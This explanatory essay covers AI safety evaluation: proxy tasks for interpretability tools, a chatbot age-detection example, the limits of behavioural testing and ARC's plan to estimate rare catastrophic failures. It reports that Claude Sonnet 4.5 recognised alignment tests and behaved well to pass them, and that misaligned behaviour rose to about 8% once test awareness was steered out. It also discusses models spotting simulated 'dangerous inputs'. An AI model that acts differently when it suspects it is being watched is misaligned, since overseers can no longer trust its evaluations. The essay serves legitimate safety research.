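Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose judging tools by their results on proxy tasks, which have a measurable outcome and stand in for a larger goal, in this case making advanced AI go well. They suggest asking whether success on the task would convince you that you had made progress towards that goal. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately these could rebuild activations and how few features they needed to do it. They now think they would have progressed faster with proxy tasks, because it was unclear what a slightly better reconstruction meant.

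For Ana's chatbot, the task could be to give fewer adults answers meant for children, without giving more children answers meant for adults. The childhood probe would have to help with this more than a text monitor or a simple instruction to check the user's stated age. It could do so even if nobody fully understood what it measured.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the approach but objects that it doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the goal. Suppose all the children in the test set state their age, but many real children don't. A change that makes the chatbot rely on stated ages would improve the score, but the chatbot might start giving cider recipes to ten-year-olds who don't state their age. The researchers could discover this only by checking something outside the task, such as complaints from parents.

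### When behaviour is a poor check

Behaviour can also mislead, most obviously when a model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. After Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

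The 0% was clearly misleading, but 8% may not be the rate in real use. The steering only partly removed the awareness, and it could have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. Even so, this is close to what Redwood Research recommends, because an internal tool led to bad behaviour that anyone can examine.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Developers can't safely test a model's behaviour in these situations directly. They can build an imitation, but the model may recognise it and behave well for that reason.

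Rare behaviour is hard to catch by testing, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million responses, a test of 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would take about three million responses. The test would also have to include the kind of situation that triggers the behaviour, which may be one that nobody has thought of.

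The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure from the algorithm the model has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to do this by tracking the structure that training adds to the model. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if they had never seen it fail. Many parts of the plan still have to be developed.

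Researchers could partly check such estimates against behaviour. They could estimate how often a model does something harmless but unusual, such as replying to an English message in Welsh, then count how often it happens in a few million responses. Accurate estimates for events that occur once in 10,000 responses would give some reason to trust an estimate for an event too rare to count. That reason would be weaker if the catastrophic behaviour came from a different mechanism, or if developers had already trained the model to make the estimate low.
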